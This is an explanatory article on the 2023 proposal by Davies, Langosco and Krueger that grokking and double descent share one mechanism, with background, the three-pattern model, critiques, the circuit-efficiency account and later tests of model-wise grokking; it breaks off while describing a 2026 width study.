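# Davies, Langosco and Krueger on grokking and double descent as one phenomenon

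## Double descent, grokking and learning speeds before the paper

In both grokking and double descent, a neural network's performance on new data improves late, after being poor or getting worse. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both come from the same learning dynamics. In their account, a network first picks up quickly learned patterns that generalize poorly, and later comes to rely on slowly learned ones that generalize well. Most parts of this argument had already been published.

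### Accuracy, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs match the right answers on a set of examples, the training set. One full pass through that set is an epoch. Researchers hold back other examples, the test set, to check whether what the network learned applies to new inputs.

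Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Loss is a finer measure, which training is designed to reduce. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, about 4.6. If it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. Both networks are almost always wrong, so loss can rise a lot while accuracy stays the same. Part of the early disagreement about grokking depends on this difference between loss and accuracy.

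A network overfits when it does well on the training set and badly on the test set. *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with polynomials fitted to noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic does very well. Higher degrees do progressively worse, up to the degree just high enough to pass through every noisy point, where the fit to the true curve is terrible. At degree 1,000, many polynomials pass through all the points. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the polynomial it arrives at tracks the true curve quite closely.

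Inductive bias is this tendency of a model and its training method to reach one solution when the data allow many. A reader's comment under the post showed that the polynomial result depends on this bias. The authors had built their curves from components scaled in a way that favors low degrees. With an equally natural scaling, the high-degree polynomial also overfits. The authors replied that it overfits in local spikes and still has much lower test error than the polynomial that barely fits.

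### Double descent

In textbook statistics, choosing a model's size involves a trade-off, because a model with too few parameters misses real structure and one with too many fits noise in the sample. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve as size grows, and the usual advice is to stop near the bottom. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that test error falls a second time beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model is just able to fit all its training data. They named the whole curve double descent.

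In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a frozen first layer on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error peaked when the network had 10,000 features, one per image, and at that size it had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. They attributed this to inductive bias. Past the threshold, many functions fit the data perfectly, and a larger model can represent smoother ones. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features, the norm of the weights (their overall size, which here tracks how jagged the curve is) was about 695. With 4,000 features it was about 159. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave the same double curve, so the effect is not limited to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back three decades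 before 2018, at least to work by Manfred Opper.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the finding to training time in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), the research paper behind the polynomial post. They trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In a large enough network, test error fell, rose to a peak around the time training error approached zero, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks that barely fitted the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, while in small ones it kept falling.

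To cover size and time with one idea, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of samples it can fit:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ samples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Longer training and extra parameters both raise this number. They conjectured that more complexity lowers test error when the number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and can raise it when the two are close. They left "well above" undefined and set ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb.

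Label noise, meaning training labels that the experimenters deliberately replace with wrong ones, makes double descent much easier to see. ResNet18's test error on CIFAR-10 peaks around the threshold with label noise but only levels off without it. Epoch-wise double descent seems to depend more strictly on noise. Nakkiran and colleagues' summary lists it in every noisy setting where they checked for it and in none of the clean ones, even though several clean ones show model-wise double descent. Their intuition is that effectively only one solution fits the training data at the threshold, and forcing it to fit wrong labels makes it perform badly everywhere else. They do not think noise is essential, though, and see it as a proxy for any mismatch between the true pattern and what the model family can express.

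In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) separately tracked how networks learned correct and wrong labels. With 30% of labels wrong, their largest network learned only the correctly labeled images for the first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, it fitted the wrong labels and test loss rose. Test loss then fell, even though the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

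*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and that ordinary practices such as early stopping (ending training once test performance stops improving) tend to remove it. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, a model-wise peak in test error on CIFAR-100 that remained even with the best stopping time.

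### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used much smaller and cleaner data. They trained a network on some of the entries in a table of a mathematical operation and tested it on the rest. Their best-known table is division modulo 97. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round, so 97 counts as 0 and 102 counts as 5. Dividing 5 by 3 means finding the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 3, which is 34, because 3 × 34 = 102. Every division by a nonzero number has exactly one answer, so the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations.

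The network, a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters, received each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than a quantity, so it could learn about 34 only from the equations containing 34. Power and colleagues trained it on a random half of the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to come close to perfect. They called this late jump grokking. At their usual batch size of 512 equations per step, 100,000 steps is around 11,000 passes through the same data.

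Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so for most of the time that its accuracy stayed near chance, the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions, which the accuracy curve doesn't show.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a different table, built from ways of reordering five objects, when around 25 to 30% of the data was used for training, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the two curves rise more or less together. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods. It was not required, and they left it out of the million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

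### Features learned at different speeds

In 2020 and 2021, three groups proposed an explanation of epoch-wise double descent that does not rely on model complexity. In their account, a network learns some things quickly and others slowly. If what it learns quickly begins to overfit before what it learns slowly has contributed much, test error falls, rises and falls again.

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, worked this out for linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of input features. Suppose feature $i$ has variance $v_i$, true weight $\theta_i$ and step size $\eta_i$, and the labels carry noise of variance $s^2$ over $n$ samples. With many more samples than features, its contribution to test error after $t$ steps is close to

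$$U_i(t) = v_i\theta_i^2(1-\eta_i v_i)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1-(1-\eta_i v_i)^t\right)^2$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the model learns the feature, and the right-hand term grows as the model also learns noise. Their sum traces a U-shaped curve, and the product $\eta_i v_i$ sets how soon it reaches its minimum. In the worked example, two features share a step size of 0.05 but have variances of 1 and 0.0225, so the model learns one about 44 times more slowly than the other. Adding the two curves gives a double descent. Giving the slow feature a larger step size aligns the two minima and removes the second descent.

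Heckel and Yilmaz then tried the same remedy on real networks, using CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the layers before it. A smaller step size for that layer removed the double descent and also lowered the best test error reached during training. Slowing the later half of ResNet-18 removed its double descent too. They took this as evidence against the idea that training longer is just another way to increase complexity. Their other reason was that variance in the convolutional network (how much the outputs change from one training sample to another) kept rising throughout training, whereas it typically rises and then falls as model size increases. This makes it harder to treat model size and training time as interchangeable, as Davies and colleagues later did.

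Noise plays a larger part in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021). Its linear model adds label noise only to the fast features and leaves the slow ones clean and informative. In this model, epoch-wise double descent occurs only above a minimum noise level. Above a second, higher level, test error is lower at its first low point than at its second, so it is better to stop early. ResNet18 behaved much the same way on CIFAR-10. Stephenson and Lee saw no double descent at any width when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong, and at 10% the wide networks did best at the first low point.

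Stephenson and Lee also removed double descent in two ways. First, they reduced the training images to their 100 largest principal components, the broad variations that account for 90% of the variance, guessing that networks learn fine detail slowly. This eliminated double descent but also lowered accuracy considerably. Both results are what one would expect if the slow features are useful, though a network that has lost most of the detail in its inputs might fail to recover late in training for other reasons. Their second method is more convincing. They trained the network normally, then replaced the weights of its last layer with a calculated approximation to the values that endless training would give. Double descent disappeared at every noise level they tried up to 40%, and test error was as low as before or lower.

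These two papers differ on which part of a network is slow. Heckel and Yilmaz eliminated double descent by slowing the last layer, which they found learned too fast. Stephenson and Lee did it by moving the last layer straight to the end of its training, because they held that early layers settle quickly while the final ones go on learning. Both results support the view that mismatched timing produces the second descent, but together they leave open where in a deep network the slow learning happens.

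Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, used a teacher-student model, a standard device in statistical physics. A "teacher" is a fixed linear rule that produces the labels, and a "student" is a linear model that trains on them. The student receives the inputs through a matrix that stretches some directions and squeezes others, and it learns the stretched ones faster. For large problems its test error reduces to

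$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + Q - 2R)$$

where $R$ measures how well student and teacher line up and $Q$ measures the size of the student's weights. An untrained student has $R = Q = 0$ and an error of one half; a perfect one has $R = Q = 1$ and an error of zero. Overfitting shows up as $Q$ growing without enough $R$ to pay for it. When the stretched directions were 100,000 times stronger than the squeezed ones, the student practically never learned the latter and the curve was ordinary overfitting. With smaller ratios the slow features eventually arrived and error came down again. ResNet-18 with 15% label noise gave a similar picture as Pezeshki and colleagues varied weight decay, with a single U at intermediate strength and a double descent when the penalty was weak. The match is one of shape only, since the student is linear and has a single layer.

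### Why researchers kept the two apart

Pezeshki and colleagues came close to connecting double descent and grokking. They suggested grokking for future study, describing it as a case where the fast features alone bring training loss almost to zero and the model learns the slow ones only after a very large number of epochs.

In an appendix, Power and colleagues had written that grokking "might be distinct" from double descent, which Davies and colleagues later overstated slightly as a claim that it is distinct. Power and colleagues observed that the second descent in loss came far past the interpolation threshold, in some runs tens of thousands of epochs after training loss had become very small. They also saw the pattern only in loss, with no dip in test accuracy. The timing is a problem for the complexity account, which places the peak near the threshold. In the division task, test loss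 kept rising for about a hundred times as many steps as the network needed to fit its training data. The timing is much less of a problem for an account based on learning speeds, which sets no limit on how slowly a feature is learned. The point about accuracy is weaker, because accuracy that starts near chance has almost no room to fall.

Other differences could also have counted as evidence against a link. Epoch-wise double descent had been observed with noisy labels, while grokking happens with perfectly clean ones, and adding many random labels made generalization harder. Weight decay also seemed to have opposite effects. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments it kept the network from learning slow features, while in Power and colleagues' it improved generalization more than anything else they tried.

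Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, raised different doubts in August 2022. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, had worked out the algorithm that a small transformer learns for modular addition, and a reader asked in the comments whether this was related to deep double descent. "I'm not that convinced," Nanda replied. He found it most interesting that double descent occurs as model size and the amount of data vary, and he thought those versions did not apply to grokking at all. He granted that the epoch-wise version was closer, but in that version test loss falls before it rises. In grokking it starts at the level of a uniform guess, so he did not think the later rise should count. He still suspected that the two phenomena were similar, with some circuits in the network memorizing, others generalizing, and a switch between them. Davies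 and colleagues soon tested his objection about model size directly by training transformers of different widths on the division task.

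## The 2022–2023 proposal: three kinds of pattern learned at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger presented their proposal at a machine-learning safety workshop in 2022 and posted the paper in March 2023. The first of its two claims is that grokking, like epoch-wise double descent, occurs when a network first learns fast patterns that generalize poorly, but training ends up favoring slower patterns that generalize well. A pattern is one mechanism by which a network classifies some of its inputs. For instance, a network might memorize certain examples and use a rule of thumb for others.

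Claim 2 is that patterns should develop in much the same way when the network gets larger and training length stays fixed as they do when training gets longer. Davies and colleagues deliberately did not tie this to any one measure of capacity, such as effective model complexity. Double descent was already known to occur with both longer training and larger models, so if grokking is the same phenomenon, it should also appear as models grow. They tested this prediction on modular division. Their mathematical model supports only Claim 1.

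### How the model works

The model treats a network as a set of $n$ patterns. At time $t$, pattern $i$ classifies any given training example correctly with probability $p_i(t)$, its predictiveness, which follows an S-shaped curve:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(t - b_i)}}$$

The highest predictiveness the pattern reaches is $\gamma_i$, which is between 0 and 1. Predictiveness reaches half of this maximum at time $b_i$. The steepness of the rise is set by $\alpha_i$, and going from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes about $4.4/\alpha_i$ steps. Davies and colleagues call $\alpha_i$ the learning speed, but a pattern with a steep curve can still be learned late if $b_i$ is large, so "slow" in their account depends on both numbers.

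The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The formula assumes that patterns succeed or fail independently of one another, so training accuracy is one minus the probability that they all fail:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}(t) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p_i(t)\bigr)$$

Two patterns with a predictiveness of 0.6 each would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%.

For test accuracy, each pattern also has a generalization parameter $g_i$ between 0 and 1, which gives how often it is right on test inputs. Take any subset $A$ of the patterns. The probability that exactly those patterns succeed on an example, and no others, is

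$$P_A(t) = \prod_{i \in A} p_i(t) \prod_{j \notin A} \bigl(1 - p_j(t)\bigr)$$

Let $G(A)$ be the average of $g_i$ over the patterns in $A$. Test accuracy adds this up over all the subsets:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}(t) = \sum_{A} P_A(t)\, G(A)$$

Patterns that often succeed in training have more influence on predictions at test time. When several patterns apply to the same example, the resulting accuracy falls between their individual accuracies, so a perfect pattern and a useless one together give 50% accuracy.

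The last component is the preferred pattern, which represents the network's inductive bias. If pattern $k$ is preferred, then $G(A) = g_k$ for every subset that contains $k$, and the ordinary average applies to the other subsets. In an appendix, Davies and colleagues explain this by having each pattern cover a region of the possible inputs. Where regions overlap, a test input is assigned at random to one of the patterns covering it, except that a preferred pattern is assigned every input in its region.

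They use three patterns to model both phenomena:

- The heuristic pattern is fast and generalizes well.
- The overfitting pattern is a little slower and generalizes poorly.
- The slow-generalizing pattern is slow, generalizes well, and is the preferred one.

Davies and colleagues turn double descent into grokking by changing only the maximum predictiveness of the heuristic and the slow pattern. In double descent, the heuristic works for many examples and the slow pattern for a good share of them, while in grokking the heuristic is almost useless and the slow pattern works for every example. The overfitting pattern quickly reaches perfect predictiveness in both cases.

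### A worked example

In this illustration, whose numbers do not come from the paper, $g$ is 0.9 for the heuristic, 0 for the overfitting pattern and 1 for the slow pattern, which is preferred. An example that no pattern gets right counts as wrong. The published formula needs some such rule because it would otherwise average over an empty set. The patterns reach their maximums one at a time.

Maxima of 0.7, 1 and 0.8 produce double descent. Once the heuristic has developed, test accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The overfitting pattern then develops and covers every example. On the 70% that the heuristic also covers, accuracy is the average of 0.9 and 0, or 45%, and on the rest it is zero, so overall accuracy falls to 31.5%. Finally, the slow pattern takes over on 80% of the examples and gets them all right. Accuracy on the other 20% stays at 31.5%, which adds 6.3 points, for a total of 86.3%.

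For grokking, change the maxima to 0.02, 1 and 1.

| Stage | Training, double descent | Test, double descent | Training, grokking | Test, grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic at its maximum | 70% | 63% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Overfitting pattern at its maximum | 100% | 31.5% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Slow pattern at its maximum | 100% | 86.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with no preferred pattern | 100% | 54% | 100% | 50% |

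The grokking column also contains a small double descent, in which accuracy falls from 1.8% to 0.9% and then rises again. This is easy to miss on an ordinary accuracy plot. Power and colleagues' published accuracy curve has a small bump of this kind, which they did not mention. Davies and colleagues made it easier to see by repeating the division run and plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale.

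Both the difference in speed and the preference are necessary. The last row shows that without the preference, test accuracy still rises late but levels off at about 50%, and in the double descent case it ends below its first peak. If all three patterns in the grokking case developed at the same speed, test accuracy would be about 50% when training accuracy was 75%, and the two would reach 100% together.

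### What the model leaves out

Davies and colleagues chose the parameters by hand and did not fit them to a real training run. The three patterns have twelve adjustable numbers in total, plus the choice of which pattern to prefer, so it is not surprising that the model can reproduce both the double descent and grokking curves. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* shows how little such a match can mean with a parody, a "unified theory" in which the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks test performance in both phenomena. The match is real, but there is no reason to expect it to predict anything else.

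The model also assumes that training and test inputs are treated differently. Davies and colleagues admit in a footnote that, taken literally, this makes no sense when both sets come from the same source. Whether a real network classifies an input correctly depends on the input and the weights, not on which set the input belongs to. They included the difference to represent networks that overfit, and suggest thinking of $g_i$ as a pattern's accuracy on the new inputs it handles. The model therefore assumes the gap between training and test accuracy and cannot explain where it comes from.

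The equations have no variable for model size, so they have no bearing on Claim 2 unless one simply relabels $t$. They also have no variable for the amount of training data, although Power and colleagues had found that the delay depends heavily on it. And because the model gives only the probability of a right answer, it cannot reproduce the long rise in test loss, where the double descent in grokking is easiest to see.

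Quintin Pope, who reviewed several grokking papers in 2023, had a more basic objection. He argued that saying a network learns different patterns at different speeds does not explain why it learns some faster, or why memorizing is easier than generalizing in one domain and harder in another. He compared it to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground, and called this "repackaging an observation as an explanation." Langosco, one of the paper's three authors, replied that the purpose was to describe grokking and double descent as the same thing. On this view, the paper is more like noticing that bricks and rocks both fall, and concluding that objects fall. Langosco added that he did not think the paper made grand claims to explain everything, and offered to check whether it needed edits.

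The reply is fair, but a common description is useful only if findings about one phenomenon carry over to the other. In one encouraging case, Heckel and Yilmaz had removed double descent by adjusting the learning rates of different layers, and in 2022 Ziming Liu and colleagues found that a small network groks sooner if the part that represents the symbols has a higher learning rate than the part that computes the answer. Davies and colleagues cite this as further evidence for shared dynamics. A remedy that works on both phenomena is better evidence than two curves of similar shape, although changing learning rates can affect which solution a network reaches as well as when it gets there.

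### Why a slow pattern could win

Pope's objection applies at least as much to the preferred pattern, since Davies and colleagues assume that it wins in their model without explaining why. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They call the paper by Davies and colleagues the work most closely related to theirs, and they also describe a mechanism that generalizes, that the network learns slowly, and that training favors. Their main addition was to define this preference in terms of something they could measure. Each paper thanks an author of the other for discussion or feedback, so the two explanations were not developed independently.

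Their explanation starts from the quantity that training minimizes when it includes weight decay:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{fit}}(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L_{\text{fit}}$ is the ordinary loss on the training data, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Once it gets every training example right, it can still lower $L_{\text{fit}}$ by becoming more confident, which means larger logits and usually larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

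Suppose the network contains two circuits (internal mechanisms) that both fit the training data, one by memorizing it and the other by applying a general rule. The general circuit is more "efficient", in Varma and colleagues' term, if it produces equally large logits from smaller weights. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is faster to learn, and shifts to the general one long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

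The general rule should be more efficient than memorizing when there is enough data. A memorizing circuit must store every additional example, so it needs more weight as the dataset grows, while a rule that already covers the new examples needs no more. Memorizing should need less weight for very small datasets, and the two need the same weight at a critical dataset size in between.

Varma and colleagues first built a simulation in which the two circuits are fixed lookup tables and training adjusts only their strengths. With all three ingredients, the simulation grokked. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When the two circuits learned at equal speed, test loss fell right away. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks contain them.

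Davies, Langosco and Krueger trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while networks that had learned the general algorithm did not. The results varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks could reach the same logits with smaller weights than general ones.

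The theory also predicted an effect no one had reported, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They continued training networks that had already generalized, using only a small part of the same data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to near zero. This critical size barely changed with the strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks that would generalize only partially near the critical size, and found at least six clear cases in 200 runs, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy.

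Ungrokking is good evidence for the efficiency account because the prediction was unusual and came before the experiments. It also shows a limit of the pattern model, which treats the preferred pattern as fixed. In these experiments, the same network came to favor the other solution just because the researchers removed data. The efficiency account does not explain why general circuits develop more slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open question, so Pope's objection still holds for that half of Claim 1.

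### Weight decay in the two phenomena

In double descent, weight decay can keep a network from learning slow features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes the slow pattern prevail in grokking. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 on images with 20% label noise and varied weight decay from 0 to 0.1, stronger decay had much the same effect as a smaller model. Davies and colleagues noticed the conflict and speculated that weight decay in grokking hinders solutions based on memorization and so speeds up the one that generalizes better. Varma and colleagues later argued something close to this. The speculation doesn't explain why weight decay can block slow features in double descent but doesn't block the slow solution in grokking.

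The linear model of Pezeshki and colleagues suggests an answer. If the slow directions of the input are scaled down 100 times more than the fast ones, the student needs weights 100 times as large to make equal use of them, and a penalty on squared weights is 10,000 times as large. In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the slow solution has the smaller penalty, given enough data. Weight decay favours the solution with the smaller penalty in both cases, so the results conflict only if one expects its effect to depend on how slowly a feature is learned. The linear model cannot settle whether slow features also incur a larger penalty in a deep image network.

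If this is right, the patterns that training favors, as described in Claim 1, include two different cases. In the linear model, training favors slow features because they still reduce the training error. In grokking, almost no training error is left, and training favors the slow solution because it needs smaller weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, observed both cases in a single task, addition modulo 113 with 3,000 training examples. They trained transformers of width 8 and width 64, and test accuracy improved late in both. The smaller one could not memorize all the examples, and it generalized while its training accuracy was still rising and its weights were growing. The larger one memorized all the examples first, and its weights shrank as it generalized.

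The amount of weight decay matters as well. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a network with about 12,000 parameters, trained on addition modulo 10, grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, where the best test accuracy averaged 2%. So strong enough weight decay blocks the slow solution in grokking too, and some of the apparent conflict may come from comparing different strengths. The effect of a given strength depends on the set-up, though. Power and colleagues used a strength of 1 in most of their experiments, and it worked well.

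A harder problem for the efficiency account is that networks also grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run by Power and colleagues. Davies and colleagues' own experiments used almost none. They set its strength to 0.00001 and the learning rate to 0.001. The standard implementation multiplies the two, so over 400,000 steps weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about 0.4%. It can hardly explain why their runs favored the slow pattern.

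Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They think the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong, and suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favors efficient solutions, in addition to the effect of weight decay. This would fit the finding that grokking takes longer, but still happens, as weight decay gets weaker. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic experiments in which networks generalized without weight decay while their weights kept growing, and presents this as a contradiction of the efficiency account. The result rules out the idea that weights must shrink for grokking to occur. It is weaker evidence against the idea of relative efficiency, because without a penalty weights tend to grow whichever solution the network uses, and the relevant comparison is between two circuits that fit the data equally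 well.

*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also found that a network learned modular addition without weight decay, and gives weight decay only a supporting role. But that network trained on 80% of the table, and with that much data there is often little delay in generalization to explain. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared depths, architectures and activation functions under matched training conditions, and concluded that weight decay is the main factor controlling whether and when grokking happens. These findings are compatible if weight decay is the strongest of several influences that can favor a slow, general solution. The others are still poorly understood, and one of them probably affected the experiments that Davies and colleagues used to test Claim 2.

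## Model size in place of training time: the 2022 experiments and later tests

To test whether grokking also appears as networks grow (Claim 2), Davies and colleagues returned to division modulo 97. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head, and varied the embedding width (how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol). Runs typically lasted 400,000 steps and used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with almost no weight decay.

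### Reading the heatmap

The main result is a heatmap of test loss. The horizontal axis shows embedding width, the vertical axis shows training steps, and darker colors indicate lower loss. A dotted line marks where training accuracy reaches 90%.

Reading straight up from one width shows how a single network changes during training. Its test loss falls a little, rises steeply around the time the network fits its training data, and falls again much later, which is ordinary grokking. Reading across at one step count compares networks of different widths after the same amount of training. At step counts high enough for some networks to reach low test loss, the loss follows the same sequence as width grows. It falls, rises sharply near the width that just fits the training set, and then falls again. Davies and colleagues call this model-wise grokking and were the first to demonstrate it.

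They also plotted one horizontal slice, at 400,000 steps. Training accuracy becomes nearly perfect at widths where test accuracy is still poor, and test accuracy catches up only in wider networks, so the "delay" is measured in width instead of time. Each point is a separate transformer trained from scratch, so no single network switches from memorizing to generalizing as the width increases. The plotted lines are smoothed, so their exact shape deserves little weight. Double descent is easier to see in loss than in accuracy, where it is described as clear in the main text but faint in the caption. Still, the result answers Nanda's doubt about whether the model-size version of double descent had any counterpart in grokking.

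### The rule that 0/b = 0

Davies and colleagues also explained the small early bump in test accuracy. The network learns early in training that zero divided by any other number is zero. With half of the table held out, the test set has 4,656 equations, of which about 48 start with 0. A network that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest, with a 1 in 97 chance each time, will get about 96 right in total. The number of correct test answers briefly peaked at 96, which is about 2% accuracy, or twice the chance level.

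Accuracy on the other equations then dropped below chance. Davies and colleagues think the structure of division tables probably explains this. Among the equations that start with 5, each nonzero answer occurs exactly once. If 5/3 = 34 is in the training set, 34 is the wrong answer to every test equation that starts with 5. The same holds for equations that share a divisor. A network that has memorized the training set and tends to repeat the answers it learned for equations that start with 5 will therefore do worse than random guessing.

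Davies, Langosco and Krueger classify the 0/b rule as a heuristic pattern because the network learns it quickly and it is right wherever it applies. Memorization is then the overfitting pattern, which produces the small double descent inside grokking.

However, the experiment matches their equations only loosely. In the equations, test accuracy falls when the overfitting pattern replaces the heuristic on inputs that the heuristic had been getting right. In the experiment, Davies and colleagues attribute the fall to the other 99% of division problems, where the heuristic never applied. The equations also leave out guessing, so they have no chance level for accuracy to fall below. The first descent is also tiny, since perfect knowledge of the 0/b rule lowers test loss by only about 1% compared with spreading probability evenly over all 97 answers. Nanda's other objection, that test loss in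 grokking does not fall before it rises, is therefore wrong for division, but only because of a minor feature of the task.

### Whether larger networks simply learn faster

Pope found the model-wise result dubious. Larger models are widely observed to learn faster and generalize better for the same number of training steps, and he thought this could explain the heatmap by itself. Langosco replied that this seemed right and that nothing in the paper contradicted it.

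The concession matters more than the reply suggests. Suppose a network of width $w$ fits its training data after $T_{\text{fit}}(w)$ steps and generalizes after $T_{\text{gen}}(w)$ steps, and that both times get shorter as $w$ increases. After $t$ steps, the networks that have memorized but not yet generalized are those with

$$T_{\text{fit}}(w) \le t < T_{\text{gen}}(w)$$

If networks grok at every width, and wider ones go through the stages sooner, then comparing widths at a suitable point in training must show model-wise grokking, because narrower networks have not yet fitted the data and wider ones have already generalized. The observation is real, but it follows from ordinary grokking plus a general speed-up, so it adds little support for Claim 2.

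*How to Tame Grokking* (2026) gives a clear example of width affecting grokking through training speed. In its experiments on modular addition, plain feed-forward networks of width 64 never grokked, while networks of width 256 took about 254,000 steps on average to do so. When training also regularized the geometry of the networks' internal representations, every width-64 run grokked, after about 19,300 steps on average. The narrow networks could therefore represent the general solution, but ordinary training did not reach it in the time allowed.

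### Model size and the amount of data

Huang and colleagues varied model size and dataset size together, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They first measured two quantities for networks of different widths.

In Varma and colleagues' theory, the critical dataset size is the number of training examples above which training favors the general solution. A network of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with 3,000 training examples, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. Memorization capacity was measured by giving all 12,769 additions random answers, with the same answer for $a+b$ and $b+a$, and counting how many each network could learn. As width increases, capacity rises and the critical dataset size falls, so the two curves cross and divide the combinations of model and dataset into four regimes.

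| Regime | Size of the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Too large to memorize | Memorizes part of it, then begins to generalize while training accuracy is still rising |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorize, below the critical size | Memorizes it and does not generalize |
| Semi-grokking | Small enough to memorize, near the critical size | Memorizes it, then generalizes partially |
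| Grokking | Small enough to memorize, above the critical size | Memorizes it, then generalizes almost perfectly |

"Ungrokking" here includes networks that never generalized, whereas Varma and colleagues used the word for networks that generalized and then lost that ability.

The framework predicts when model-wise double descent should occur. If data are scarce, larger networks move from progression into ungrokking and then through semi-grokking towards grokking, so final test accuracy rises, falls and rises again with size. With plenty of data, they move directly from progression to grokking, and accuracy only improves. Huang and colleagues checked this with widths from 4 to 100, averaging 11 runs for each setting. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy fell to zero between widths 24 and 40 and then partly recovered. With 3,000, the dip was shallower and fell between widths 28 and 36, and with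 4,000 or 5,000 there was no dip.

They then made the general rule harder to learn, but no harder or easier to memorize, by changing the task to $(a+b)^2$ modulo 113. This should raise the critical dataset size and make double descent more visible. With 3,000 examples, accuracy fell to zero at width 24, which it had not done for plain addition. This is better evidence than a resemblance between curves, because the framework predicted that this change would deepen the dip.

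Huang and colleagues also saw model-wise grokking, which disappeared when they added data. Unlike Davies and colleagues, who point to learning speed, they argue that efficiency determines whether a model memorizes or generalizes, as in Varma and colleagues' theory. They describe the proposed duality between model size and training time as still unverified. Their results therefore support a link between grokking and double descent, but not the idea that size works like time.

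It is also uncertain how far the fall in critical dataset size extends beyond arithmetic. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained small transformers to classify film reviews and found that larger models needed more data to generalize well, the opposite of the result for addition. The two results are hard to compare, because Zhu and colleagues had to start training from weights ten times their usual size to make grokking happen on reviews, and this may affect large and small models differently. They too use the term model-wise grokking, but for how the critical dataset size changes with model size.

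### Timing memorization and generalization separately

Song and Ye, two Harvard researchers, measured the speeds directly in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They used transformers much like those of Davies and colleagues, with two layers and one attention head, and trained them on half of the division table. They varied the width and repeated the experiment for ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten runs per setting. Their weight decay was 1.0, which is 100,000 times as strong as that of Davies and colleagues. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

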